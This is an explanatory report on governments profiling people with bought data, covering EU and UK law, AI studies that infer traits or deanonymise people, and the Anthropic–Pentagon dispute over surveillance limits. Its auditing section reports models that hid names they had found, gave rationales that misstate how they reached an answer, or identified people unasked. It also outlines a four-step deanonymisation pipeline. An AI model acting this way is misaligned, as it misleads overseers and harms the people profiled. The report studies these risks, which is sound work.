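An EU directive makes airlines send booking data on passengers to a police unit in each country. Software compares the data with lists of wanted people and with criteria meant to pick out unknown suspects. The Belgian human rights group Ligue des droits humains challenged this, and the CJEU upheld the directive but read it narrowly (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19*, 2022).

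The Court ruled that the police may not use self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* draws attention to the Court's concern about the opacity of artificial intelligence. If nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, the passenger can't effectively challenge the result in court. The ban's scope is debatable, as Verfassungsblog (2023) noted. It clearly covers software that adjusts its own weights after each flight. A model that engineers train on past data, check and then freeze may be allowed, although it could be just as hard to explain.

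The Court also acknowledged that in 2018 and 2019, human checks found at least five of every six people flagged by the systems had been wrongly matched. It held that the scheme's value depended on those checks and that governments must give staff clear criteria for making them. Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria work, and may see them in a court case, except where state security is at stake.

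The ruling also bars governments from using the data to improve border controls or combat illegal immigration, and requires them to delete passengers' records after six months unless something has linked those passengers to terrorism or serious crime.

### The AI Act

The GDPR governs the processing of personal data, whatever tool is used. The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems and puts duties on both the company that makes a system (the provider) and the organisation that uses it (the deployer).

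The Act bans social scoring outright, in which an AI system rates people over time by their behaviour or personal traits and the score leads to harmful treatment. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that the ban applies only when all its conditions are met. The harmful treatment must happen in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, which is close to Nissenbaum's test, or be unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did.

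The European Commission's non-binding guidelines include official uses among their examples. According to Mondaq, one is a welfare agency that uses various unrelated data to estimate how likely families are to commit fraud. But most official scoring remains legal. *Scoring EU citizen in the AI era* explains that systems for detecting benefit fraud or terrorist risk would normally count as "high-risk", which the Act permits under conditions, though the article argues that the ban still has some practical effect. A fraud score built from a claimant's own benefit file would probably be high-risk, while one that also used her social media habits might be illegal.

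The Act also bans predicting crime solely from a person's profile, and building face recognition databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet, as eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* summarises.

#### High-risk systems

The high-risk list includes systems that officials use to:

- decide who gets public benefits, or reduce or reclaim them
- assess the risk that someone will commit or repeat a crime, within the limits of the ban
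- judge whether a migrant or traveller poses a security risk, or help to examine visa and asylum applications

Providers must test these systems, document them and design them so that people can oversee them. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to trained staff with the authority to overrule the system, keep its logs and tell people that they are subject to it. Public bodies must also assess the effects on people's rights before they first use one. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in it.

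The Act also makes an agency the provider, with the maker's duties, if it uses an ordinary AI product for a high-risk purpose the maker didn't intend. The original maker has to cooperate, unless it clearly stated that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, added fines for makers who don't cooperate. A broker can still avoid the duty to cooperate with a line in its terms, much as American brokers use contracts to stay outside the credit reporting law, but in Europe the agency is then responsible.

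The AI Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, so MiDAS would probably fall outside the Act. It would still come under Article 22 of the GDPR.

#### What the public can't see

Public bodies must register their high-risk systems in an EU database. According to RGPD's *Article 49 Registration*, entries on policing, migration and border control go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security or defence.

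The United States is more open on this point, since DHS's public list includes BI's Hurricane Score. A European immigration agency that used a similar score would enter it in the closed section.

#### The dates after the 2026 amendment

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans, including social scoring |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the rest of the Act |
| 2 December 2027 | The main duties for high-risk systems in areas such as benefits, policing and migration, originally due in August 2026 |
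| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The delay came partly from a lack of technical standards to show companies how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026.

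A benefits office that starts using a vendor's fraud score in November 2027 could keep using it until August 2030 without meeting the new duties, unless the vendor significantly changes the design. The right to an explanation was not itself delayed, but it covers only systems classed as high-risk, and the rules for classifying them don't apply until December 2027, so people probably can't use that right before then.

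In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo criticises the amendment from the opposite side. She argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are mostly cosmetic, giving companies more time but much the same burden. One change could help people whom officials score. Agencies may now, as an exception and under strict conditions, process sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias. Without such data, a city can hardly check whether its fraud model treats ethnic groups differently.

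### Three national tests

The Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom show how differently courts and governments treat official software.

SyRI was a Dutch system that combined government records, such as those on taxes, benefits, housing and debts, to flag people who might be committing fraud. Agencies used it in poorer neighbourhoods and didn't tell the people it flagged. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down the law behind it for not doing enough to protect private life under the European Convention. The state wouldn't reveal the model, so the judges couldn't check how it worked or whether it discriminated. They did not decide whether a SyRI flag was an automated decision under the GDPR. The state did not appeal, but in 2024 parliament passed a law that critics call "Super SyRI". It lets certain partnerships of public bodies, some of which include private companies,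 pool and analyse data about fraud and organised crime.

Spain's BOSCO program decides who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Electricity companies submit a customer's details, and the government's software returns the answer. Civio, a Spanish transparency group, found that BOSCO turned down people who were entitled to the discount, including some widowed pensioners, and asked for the source code. The government refused, citing copyright and security. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to hand over the code, reasoning that citizens need to be able to check software that determines their rights.

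BOSCO complements the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. Source code would not explain a decision to most claimants, but a programmer can use it to find an error that affects thousands of them. However, the state owned BOSCO, and a private vendor would have a stronger claim to secrecy.

Britain, by contrast, has loosened its rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. Since February 2026, organisations have been able to let a computer make serious decisions on almost any legal basis, provided they tell the person affected and let them comment, contest the result and get a human to intervene. The old prohibition survives mainly for decisions based on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Police may withhold the safeguards, for instance to protect an investigation, if a human reconsiders the decision soon afterwards. British courts don't have to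 follow SCHUFA, because the judgment came after the UK left the EU.

The change matters less for a benefits office than for a lender, because parliament could already authorise automated decisions. Automation can also help claimants when it approves them quickly. But the new rule relies more on people complaining after the decision.

### Ana in Vienna

Ana would have a better chance of correcting the mistake in Vienna than in Ohio. She could ask the agency where it got her data, and it would generally have to name the broker. She could then have the broker correct her address, and the broker would have to tell the customers who had received the wrong one, unless that was impossible or took disproportionate effort. She wouldn't need to prove that the address was a "consumer report". But if she asked only the agency to correct its file, the agency wouldn't have to tell the broker.

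Ana could also claim compensation for her late fees, and for distress, which the American Privacy Act doesn't cover. When several controllers share responsibility for harm from the same processing, the GDPR makes each one liable for the whole amount, and whoever pays can recover a share from the others. She could then sue the broker or the agency, whichever was easier to reach. But they would probably argue that selling an address and suspending a benefit are separate operations, and that each is liable only for its own.

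European law also protects visa applicants more than US law does. In 2020 the CJEU held that a country refusing a short-stay visa because another member state objects must name that state and give the essence of its reasons, so that the applicant can appeal. Sandra Muñoz had no such right when the United States refused her husband a visa.

In Europe, as in the United States, people may not learn that an agency used bought data about them. A broker that gets someone's data from another company is supposed to tell that person within a month, but it can claim that contacting millions of phone users would take disproportionate effort. The agency may mention bought data only in a general privacy notice. Ana's letter could therefore read only "residence not confirmed", leaving her to guess that she should ask about a data broker.

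The law has not stopped the trade in location data either. Years after the GDPR took effect, a broker gave German journalists data on the movements of security personnel. Many of those people could have demanded a copy of their data if they had known which company to ask.

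## What do general-purpose AI models change?

Most of the tools in the earlier cases computed one kind of result from a fixed list of inputs, as BI's Hurricane Score does. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do many tasks that nobody built it for. An official can load records of someone's posts, purchases and movements into it, ask a question in ordinary English, and have it write up the answer as a case file.

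Suppose Ana's benefits agency buys her card payments and the broker's location file, and adds her public posts. A caseworker asks the model whether Ana lives with a partner. Her phone is at Mill Lane at night, she buys men's razors every month and she once posted a photograph of dinner for two, so the model drafts a page concluding that she does. In fact, the razors and the dinner were for her patient. When another caseworker asks whether she has undeclared earnings, the model drafts a second page from the same records. The agency did not buy either conclusion from a company.

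In *HiCoTraj* (2025), software turns the coordinates in a person's movement records into a written diary of their week, and a language model infers demographic traits from the diary. The model needs no training on people whose traits are already known. A language model would therefore also answer the question of who will contribute to society, which ICE gave up on in 2018, although there are still no known right answers to check its answers against.

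### From traits to names

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first comprehensive study of how well language models infer personal traits. The researchers asked nine models to infer eight traits, including location, sex and income, from the public comments of 520 Reddit users. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4 placed a writer in Melbourne based on a comment about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre drivers make there.

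GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' labels for 85.5 percent of the traits. The researchers had made these labels by reading the profiles and never asked the users. GPT-4 did best on sex (97.8 percent) and worst on income (62.5 percent). Its accuracy on place was 86.2 percent, and still about 55 percent after a commercial tool had removed place names and similar details. The researchers spent 112 hours labelling the profiles by hand, while GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20.

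By 2026 researchers had moved from inferring people's traits to identifying them by name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts, removed anything that directly identified the writer, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the others. Of the names it gave, 90 percent were right (its precision), and it correctly named 67 percent of all the users (its recall). The researchers acknowledge that people who link their accounts publicly are easier to identify than people who are hiding their identity.

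They also tested a search in the other direction, which an agency might run if it knew a critic's name and wanted her anonymous account. They looked for 987 LinkedIn users among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts:

1. A language model summarised each account.
2. Software converted the summaries into numbers and listed the 100 accounts most similar to the LinkedIn profile.
3. A cheap model picked the likeliest account or none.
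4. A stronger model checked the pick and rated its confidence.

When the researchers set the confidence threshold so that 99 percent of matches were right, the method found 45 percent of the accounts. An older statistical method found 0.1 percent.

Location data can lead to a name too. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) describes a test with 43 recruits in Switzerland. The researchers simulated three weeks of phone locations around each person's real home and workplace, imitating the noise in a broker's file. AI agents worked out the likely home and workplace, checked the building in a national register, and searched directories and social media for the person. The agents named 18 people correctly and one wrongly. The researchers judged that only 25 of the 43 were identifiable. A 2007 experiment with simpler software and a phone directory named about 5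 percent of its drivers.

In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to collect facts about a person, starting from a name and an employer. For 30 computer scientists who had consented, the agent found about 96 facts per person, of which 93 percent were right and about seven were false. Human experts found about 15 facts per person, all correct. In a second test, 30 volunteers from varied occupations checked the facts the agent had collected about them, and 92 percent were right.

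One participant's posts showed cafés near work, weekends in another city and meals at expensive restaurants. The agent used these posts to infer the participant's weekly commute, the location of the family home and a wealth bracket. The participant confirmed all three inferences, though no single source stated any of them.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, October 2026) tested 15 model set-ups on 822 invented interviews, each written around public facts about a real person. The best five correctly identified 47 to 48 percent of the people, and two of those five used models that anyone can download. On a sample of 143 interviews that at least one set-up had already solved, a small OpenAI model from April 2025 identified 42 percent of the people, and the company's GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95 percent.

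### What a million profiles would cost

| Study | What the model starts with | Result | Cost per person | Cost for a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staab and colleagues | Reddit comments | 85.5% of traits right | About 4 cents | About $38,000 |
| Lermen and colleagues | Forum posts | 67% named correctly, 7% wrongly | $1 to $4 | $1 million to $4 million |
| Chen and colleagues | Name and employer | 93% of facts right | Under $3 | Under $3 million |
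| Thees and colleagues | Phone locations | 42% named correctly, 2% wrongly | $2.24 | $2.24 million |

These sums leave out the price of the data and depend on results from a few dozen or a few hundred people holding for a million. Still, they are small for a government. A million location profiles would cost about twice what CBP spent on three kinds of software in September 2019. Each run took 17 minutes, so running 1,000 at once would produce the million profiles in about 12 days.

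Having human analysts research a million people would cost about $6 million at $20 an hour, the rate Staab's team assumed. Chen's experts took about 18 minutes per person, which comes to some 304,000 hours, or about 150 analysts working for a year. For web research, then, using a model saves an agency a modest amount of money. The agency gains more from not having to recruit, train and supervise 150 people, any of whom might object to the work.

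At the rates in the location study, a million profiles would yield about 419,000 correct names and 23,000 wrong ones. The estimate of wrong names is based on one mistake among 43 people, so the true number could easily be several times larger or smaller.

### Labour as a hidden limit

American law rarely limits what officials conclude from records they hold lawfully, but that mattered less when every conclusion took somebody's time. An office with ten analysts and records on a million people had to choose whom to look at, and usually wanted a reason, such as a tip. If an AI model can review a person's records for two dollars, the office can profile everyone first and then find reasons to look more closely at particular people, using the same records under the same law.

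Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center argued in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (Just Security, July 2026) that language models let agencies "process more data with fewer people" because the models can take in raw reports and posts. Earlier platforms linked datasets through shared identifiers such as phone numbers, after analysts had sorted the information into categories. With these models, an analyst can also start from a trait and ask who has it. Patel's examples include who holds "unAmerican" views and who is likely to organise an anti-abortion rally.

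Her follow-up in Just Security, *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, applies the argument to existing rules. Intelligence agencies must generally delete what they collect about Americans after five years, unless a senior official determines in writing that it serves an authorised foreign intelligence need. Staff can write only a limited number of justifications, but a model could draft thousands. An official who signed 1,000 in an eight-hour day would have less than 30 seconds for each.

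Others also argue that AI can reduce the labour of surveillance. Scott (2026), in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, expects agencies to escape the limits of "human capacity to manually sort through data". *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the labour that surveillance needs. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI can assemble scattered data into a picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale" (Axios, *AI's mass surveillance problem*). Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that the department already has sufficient policy on AI. Surveillance may also need less expertise. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), ChatGPT gave usable answers to 33 of 55 direct requests for help with surveillance, which included methods for profiling individuals.

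Officers still have to knock on doors and make arrests, so the argument is strongest where the official act itself takes little work. Stopping a benefit or revoking a visa takes a few clicks and a letter, so an agency that profiled a million people could act on many of the profiles.

### Poor data and false leads

The success rates in these experiments may not hold when agencies use the same methods, because the data differs. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of the research, notes that profiling studies tend to use curated material that contains personal clues, while real online activity is noisy. Much of the evidence here comes from such selected material. Staab's team chose forums likely to reveal traits, and Chen's first subjects were academics with public lists of publications. But governments also have addresses, tax records and immigration files that the researchers didn't. The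 published rates are probably too high for an average person whom the state knows nothing about, and could be too low for someone on whom it has extensive records.

Another objection is that agencies would get too many false leads. Lermen's team estimated from a test on Reddit accounts that even if only one person in 10,000 had an account to find, their method could find 9 percent of those accounts with 90 percent precision. Among a million people, 100 would have an account, and the method would find nine. For 90 percent precision, it could wrongly match only one of the other 999,900 people. The researchers tested about 5,000 people without a match, which is too few to detect such a rare error. If the method wrongly matched one person in 10,000, it would more likely than not have made no mistakes in their test. Among the million, it would then produce about 100 wrong matches alongside the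 nine right ones.

Agencies could discard many false leads by asking the model how sure it is. In Wen and Li's test, only 18 to 45 percent of all the names from the six strongest set-ups with web search were right, but 89 to 97 percent of the names rated as high or very high confidence were right. The ratings would need testing for each model, because Gemini 3.1 Pro's names were right 97 percent of the time when it rated its confidence "very high" and 44 percent when it rated it "high". Every interview in the test also came from a real person who could be found, which an agency couldn't count on.

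False leads overwhelm an agency only if it has to follow up all of them, as police do when they are looking for one bomber. An immigration team that has to make eight arrests a day can start at the top of the list and ignore the rest, harming the people who are ranked near the top by mistake.

### What an auditor would have to check

Journalists could test Rotterdam's welfare model by changing one fact about a person and comparing the scores. A general-purpose model has no single score to compare. Its answer can depend on the wording of the question, the version of the model and what a web search returned that day. Patel points out that a model may give materially different answers to the same question. If it calls a claimant suspicious in six runs out of ten, a caseworker who runs it once will see only one answer, with no sign that the model often gives the opposite one. An auditor would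 need the exact question, the records and the same model, and would have to run the model many times. Even the location study ran each case only once, so it can't show how much the results vary.

Instructions also affect models differently. When Wen and Li told the models not to identify anyone, average accuracy on the 143 interviews fell from 75 to 22 percent. GPT-5.6 Terra, at its highest reasoning setting, stopped naming people altogether, but Meta's Llama 4 Maverick correctly named slightly more people than before. In 37 percent of the responses that withheld a name, the agent had already found it during its search, which an auditor who read only the answers would miss.

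Models can also identify someone when nobody has asked them to. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave agents an anonymised file and a second source with overlapping clues. Claude 4.5 identified the person in 16 of 20 cases, even though the task was framed as ordinary analysis. This weakens rules that require a logged request before someone is identified. Intelligence reports usually replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", and an analyst who wants the name must apply for it. Patel warns that a model could recover the name without an application, leaving no obvious record.

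A written explanation may not show how the model reached its answer. In about half of its correct identifications, Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, searched for the person's name before that name had appeared in any search result. It had evidently guessed from what it learned in training and then looked for support. A wrong guess could produce a case file that looks just as well sourced, because the reader sees the web pages but not the order in which the model found them.

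The shop's record of the razors in Ana's file is accurate, and so is the log of her phone's positions. The only false record is the agency's own page, so she has no broker's record to correct. This helps her in one way, since the agency can't blame a seller. In Vienna, the agency would be the controller and would have to correct the page. But SCHUFA had to explain its score because it had calculated one, and no outside company has calculated anything about Ana.

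### What could get better

Models can be designed to leave a better record of how they reached a conclusion than many older tools do. The agents in the location study recorded the result of each stage and kept a list of unresolved doubts. They also stopped when the evidence was weak, naming no one in 14 of the 16 cases where identification wasn't possible. *GraphProfiler* (2026) describes a system that links its inferences to the posts behind them. It got 86.7 percent of traits right on a standard test and cited evidence for over 98 percent of its predictions. Deleting the cited posts reduced its accuracy much more than deleting the same number of random posts, so the citations generally pointed to evidence that affected its predictions.

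A system can keep a good log and still rely on a bad assumption. The location agents treated the place where a phone spends its nights as the likely home, and later stages could add to that finding but not revise it. The researchers barred revisions to prevent circular reasoning. In Ana's case, the agents would keep treating Mill Lane as her likely home, whatever they found later. An inspector could at least see from the log at which stage the mistake happened.

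Agencies could also run a second search for innocent explanations. At $2.24 per claim, searching for evidence that claimants were genuine would have cost about $2.5 million for all 1.1 million unemployment claims that California suspended. Published tests of such searches are hard to find, and one result suggests that models would need explicit instructions. When Wen and Li replaced true details in the interviews with false ones, several models identified the contradictions but attributed them to transcription errors and kept their candidate. This was correct in the experiment, but someone under false suspicion would need such contradictions to count in their defence.

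Appeals could also take less work if models point reviewers to the relevant pages, as the assistant for default judgments did. Chen's team used its profiles to help volunteers ask websites to delete information about them, and the sites removed the original material and later copies. A similar assistant could help Ana gather her lease, work rota and patient's address in an evening, but she would first need a letter telling her that a model had concluded she lived with a partner.

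## Can AI companies limit how governments use their models on personal data?

A company that makes a language model can refuse to sell it to an agency such as Ana's, or sell it on terms that forbid some uses. In February 2026 the Pentagon dropped Anthropic over such terms. One of the last points in dispute was whether the Pentagon could use Claude to analyse data it had bought about Americans.

### What the Pentagon asked for

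American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, often through other companies' platforms. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses", according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

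On 24 February Secretary of War Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. He called its concerns understandable but said the Pentagon had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it. If Anthropic refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it.

Anthropic's chief executive refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He used these purchases as his example of surveillance that is legal only because the law hasn't caught up with AI.

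Bang and Gallagher's *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance* summarises a *New York Times* report that talks between the two sides broke down over unclassified commercial bulk data on Americans. According to the report, Anthropic agreed that the National Security Agency could use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but would not let the Pentagon use Claude to collect and analyse the commercial data. Dataconomy's *Anthropic resumes $200 million US Defense Department contract talks* adds that Anthropic had refused to delete a clause forbidding "analysis of bulk acquired data". According to The Decoder, the *Atlantic* reported that the Pentagon was by then willing to remove phrases such as "as appropriate", which had softened its promises in earlier drafts.

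Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", WFMD reported. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said the Pentagon was "not the FBI" or DHS, according to *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026).

Both sides may have been sincere, because they seem to have used "surveillance" in different senses. If the word covers only what the law forbids, buying an openly sold file doesn't count, and a government that promises not to conduct mass surveillance can still buy it. Amodei was describing what a model could do with the file afterwards.

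### The blacklisting and two court rulings

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and said no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal letter was narrower, and Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

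Trump's order also applied to civilian agencies. DHS leaders called for firewall blocks to keep all staff off Anthropic's tools. DHS, the department behind most of the immigration cases, gave up the models of a company that had publicly refused to help with mass surveillance, but could keep using models from companies that hadn't.

The Pentagon relied on two supply chain laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. One law covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a national security system. The other covers risks from "any person," including manipulating a product to disrupt its use.

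Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic under the first law on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism, and had no reasonable basis for calling it a saboteur. The Pentagon's case consisted of a four-page memo warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, but the evidence showed that Anthropic couldn't reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government's conduct also undermined its case. The morning after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "we are very close here". Weeks later, officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's newest model, Mythos.

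Under the second law, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that had stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. A dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed using Claude in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed. In his view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for the company's opinions about regulating AI.

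The two judges read similar events differently. Judge Lin found that Claude had refused some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She also found it undisputed that, before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to the overseas use.

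Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against Judge Lin's ruling. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the court had not ruled on the request by mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Neither Judge Lin nor the D.C. Circuit has decided whether the Pentagon may run a language model over bought data about Americans.

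### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within a day and published part of the wording. According to the company's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes" but not for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. After public criticism, the two sides added clauses on 2 March that forbid intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance. The Pentagon also accepted that this rules out deliberate tracking "through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

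On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists them as Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. Google had already accepted "any lawful government purpose", according to a Reuters report carried by Hiru News. The announcement gave only a general standard, which DW quotes as "lawful operational use", so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's March clauses also apply to its May agreement.

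Much depends on a few words:

| Wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| "Unconstrained monitoring" of "private information" | Monitoring under some constraint, and bought data, which agencies have treated as public |
| "Intentionally" and "deliberate" | Americans whose records are in a file bought for another purpose |
| "U.S. persons" | Foreign students and most other noncitizens without a green card |
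| "Lawful" | Any use that no statute or court has forbidden |

Suppose a Pentagon analyst buys location data on 200,000 phones detected near a foreign port, 3,000 of which belong to American sailors and tourists. To find smugglers, she asks an AI model to profile every owner. The Pentagon could say that it never deliberately monitored the 3,000 Americans, but it would still have a profile of each of them, which an official could look up by name a year later.

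The reported Anthropic clause would be easier to enforce because it forbids an activity regardless of its purpose. An inspector can determine whether a file was bought in bulk much more easily than they can determine what an analyst intended. But a rule that broad would also block harmless work, such as using purchased shipping data to predict port traffic, unless the contract made exceptions.

OpenAI's March amendment goes further than the law because it bars the Pentagon from deliberately tracking Americans with data it may generally buy. The Pentagon also said its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, wouldn't use the service without a new agreement. OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance laws as they stand now, so loosening them later wouldn't expand what the Pentagon can do under it. This offers less protection against data purchases, since current law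 already allows most of them.

The "lawful" standard has one advantage for privacy. If a court rules after *Chatrie* that agencies need a warrant to buy location data, every contract with this standard will become stricter without renegotiation. Until then, each agency decides for itself what is lawful, and it can be wrong, as DHS was when it bought phone locations.

### Published policies

AI developers also publish usage policies for all customers. These are the rules most relevant to officials, as they stood at the end of 2025:

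| Developer | Profiling | Predicting crime | Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No scoring of people's trustworthiness or social behaviour without notice or consent | No predictive policing | No tracking of a person's location or communications without consent |
| OpenAI | No profiling with private information without authorisation | No predictions based only on personal traits or profiling | No monitoring of private information without authorisation |
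| Google | No use of personal data without any consent the law requires | No specific rule | No tracking or monitoring without consent |
| Meta (Llama models) | No inferring of private information without a legal right to it | No specific rule | No specific rule |

Most of these rules depend on consent or legal authority, and a government agency can usually claim one or the other. Ana allowed the weather app to use her location, and her benefits form probably allowed the agency to check her claim. Like the EU's ban, OpenAI's rule on predicting crime covers only predictions based on a profile alone, so it no longer applies once police add an arrest record.

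Government customers can also negotiate their own terms, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, and companies can change their policies at any time. In January 2024 OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses. In February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to build surveillance technology that violates international norms.

### Who would notice a breach?

Anthropic would not have known if the Pentagon had broken its terms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the limits on military use were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts or enforce the limits by technical means. The version of Claude for national security users gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores either. This lack of access helped the company in court, since it would be hard to sabotage a system without access to it, but it also meant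 that Anthropic relied on the Pentagon to comply with its ban on mass surveillance.

OpenAI says its arrangement is better because it keeps the models on cloud servers, runs its own safety software there and involves staff with security clearances. It would probably notice some breaches, such as a request to list Americans who attended a protest. Many others would look like ordinary work. A request to summarise where a phone spends its nights would look the same whether the phone belonged to a foreign spy or a nurse in Ohio, and the software may not know where the data came from. An employee who recognised a breach couldn't make classified details public. OpenAI says its remedy is to end the contract, but it would then lose the income from it.

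Developers have more trouble noticing breaches of their usage policies when contractors resell their models. Anthropic often supplied its model to a contractor, which built it into a product for the military. ICE has a similar arrangement. DHS's list of AI uses shows that ICE has a Palantir tool that sorts tips from the public with commercial language models, but the entry doesn't name the companies that made the models. A developer whose policy forbids profiling may not know that ICE uses its model to help choose which tips to pursue.

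Companies have almost no control over how others use their open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An agency can run one on its own computers, where the maker gets no logs and can't switch it off. Reflection, one of the companies in the May agreements, makes such models. Freely available models did about as well as any others at identifying people in the AgentDoxx test, so an agency that lost access to a commercial model might still identify people nearly as well.

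Journalists have exposed at least one large breach that the supplier had missed. In August 2025 the *Guardian* and its partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company said it doesn't read customers' content, so it checked its own business records instead. It found support for parts of the story and shut off some of the unit's services in September. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the recordings off Microsoft's cloud within days of the first article, and that sources expected them to go to Amazon's.

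### When platforms cut off Geofeedia

Social media companies had tried something similar nine years earlier. Geofeedia sold police a map that showed public posts from any area they chose. In October 2016 the ACLU of Northern California published records showing that Facebook, Instagram and Twitter had given Geofeedia access to users' posts, and that Geofeedia had promoted its product to police as a way to monitor protests. In one marketing document, Geofeedia described how Baltimore police had run social media photographs through face recognition during the 2015 unrest over Freddie Gray's death to find people with outstanding warrants and arrest them in the crowd.

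Facebook and Instagram had cut off Geofeedia's access by the time the ACLU published its findings, and Twitter did so the same day. Geofeedia soon laid off about half its staff. In March 2017, Facebook and Instagram banned developers from using their data for surveillance tools. Cutting off access worked because Geofeedia needed a continuous supply of posts from a few companies, which could see who was using their data and stop them.

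Police still bought the information from other companies. In 2020 The Intercept reported that Dataminr, an official Twitter partner, had alerted police to protests after George Floyd's murder. Twitter and Dataminr said the alerts were news about public events, not surveillance. Other firms collected posts without the platforms' permission. In 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, sued Voyager Labs, which had sold its software to police. Meta alleged that Voyager had used more than 38,000 fake accounts to copy data from about 600,000 users. ICE now gets similar information from SocialNet and Zignal.

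An AI developer has less power over an agency than Twitter had over Geofeedia. Geofeedia needed new posts every day because live posts lose value quickly. A model already on an agency's own computers keeps working after the developer withdraws, as Claude did during the Pentagon's six-month phase-out.

### Should a company have a say?

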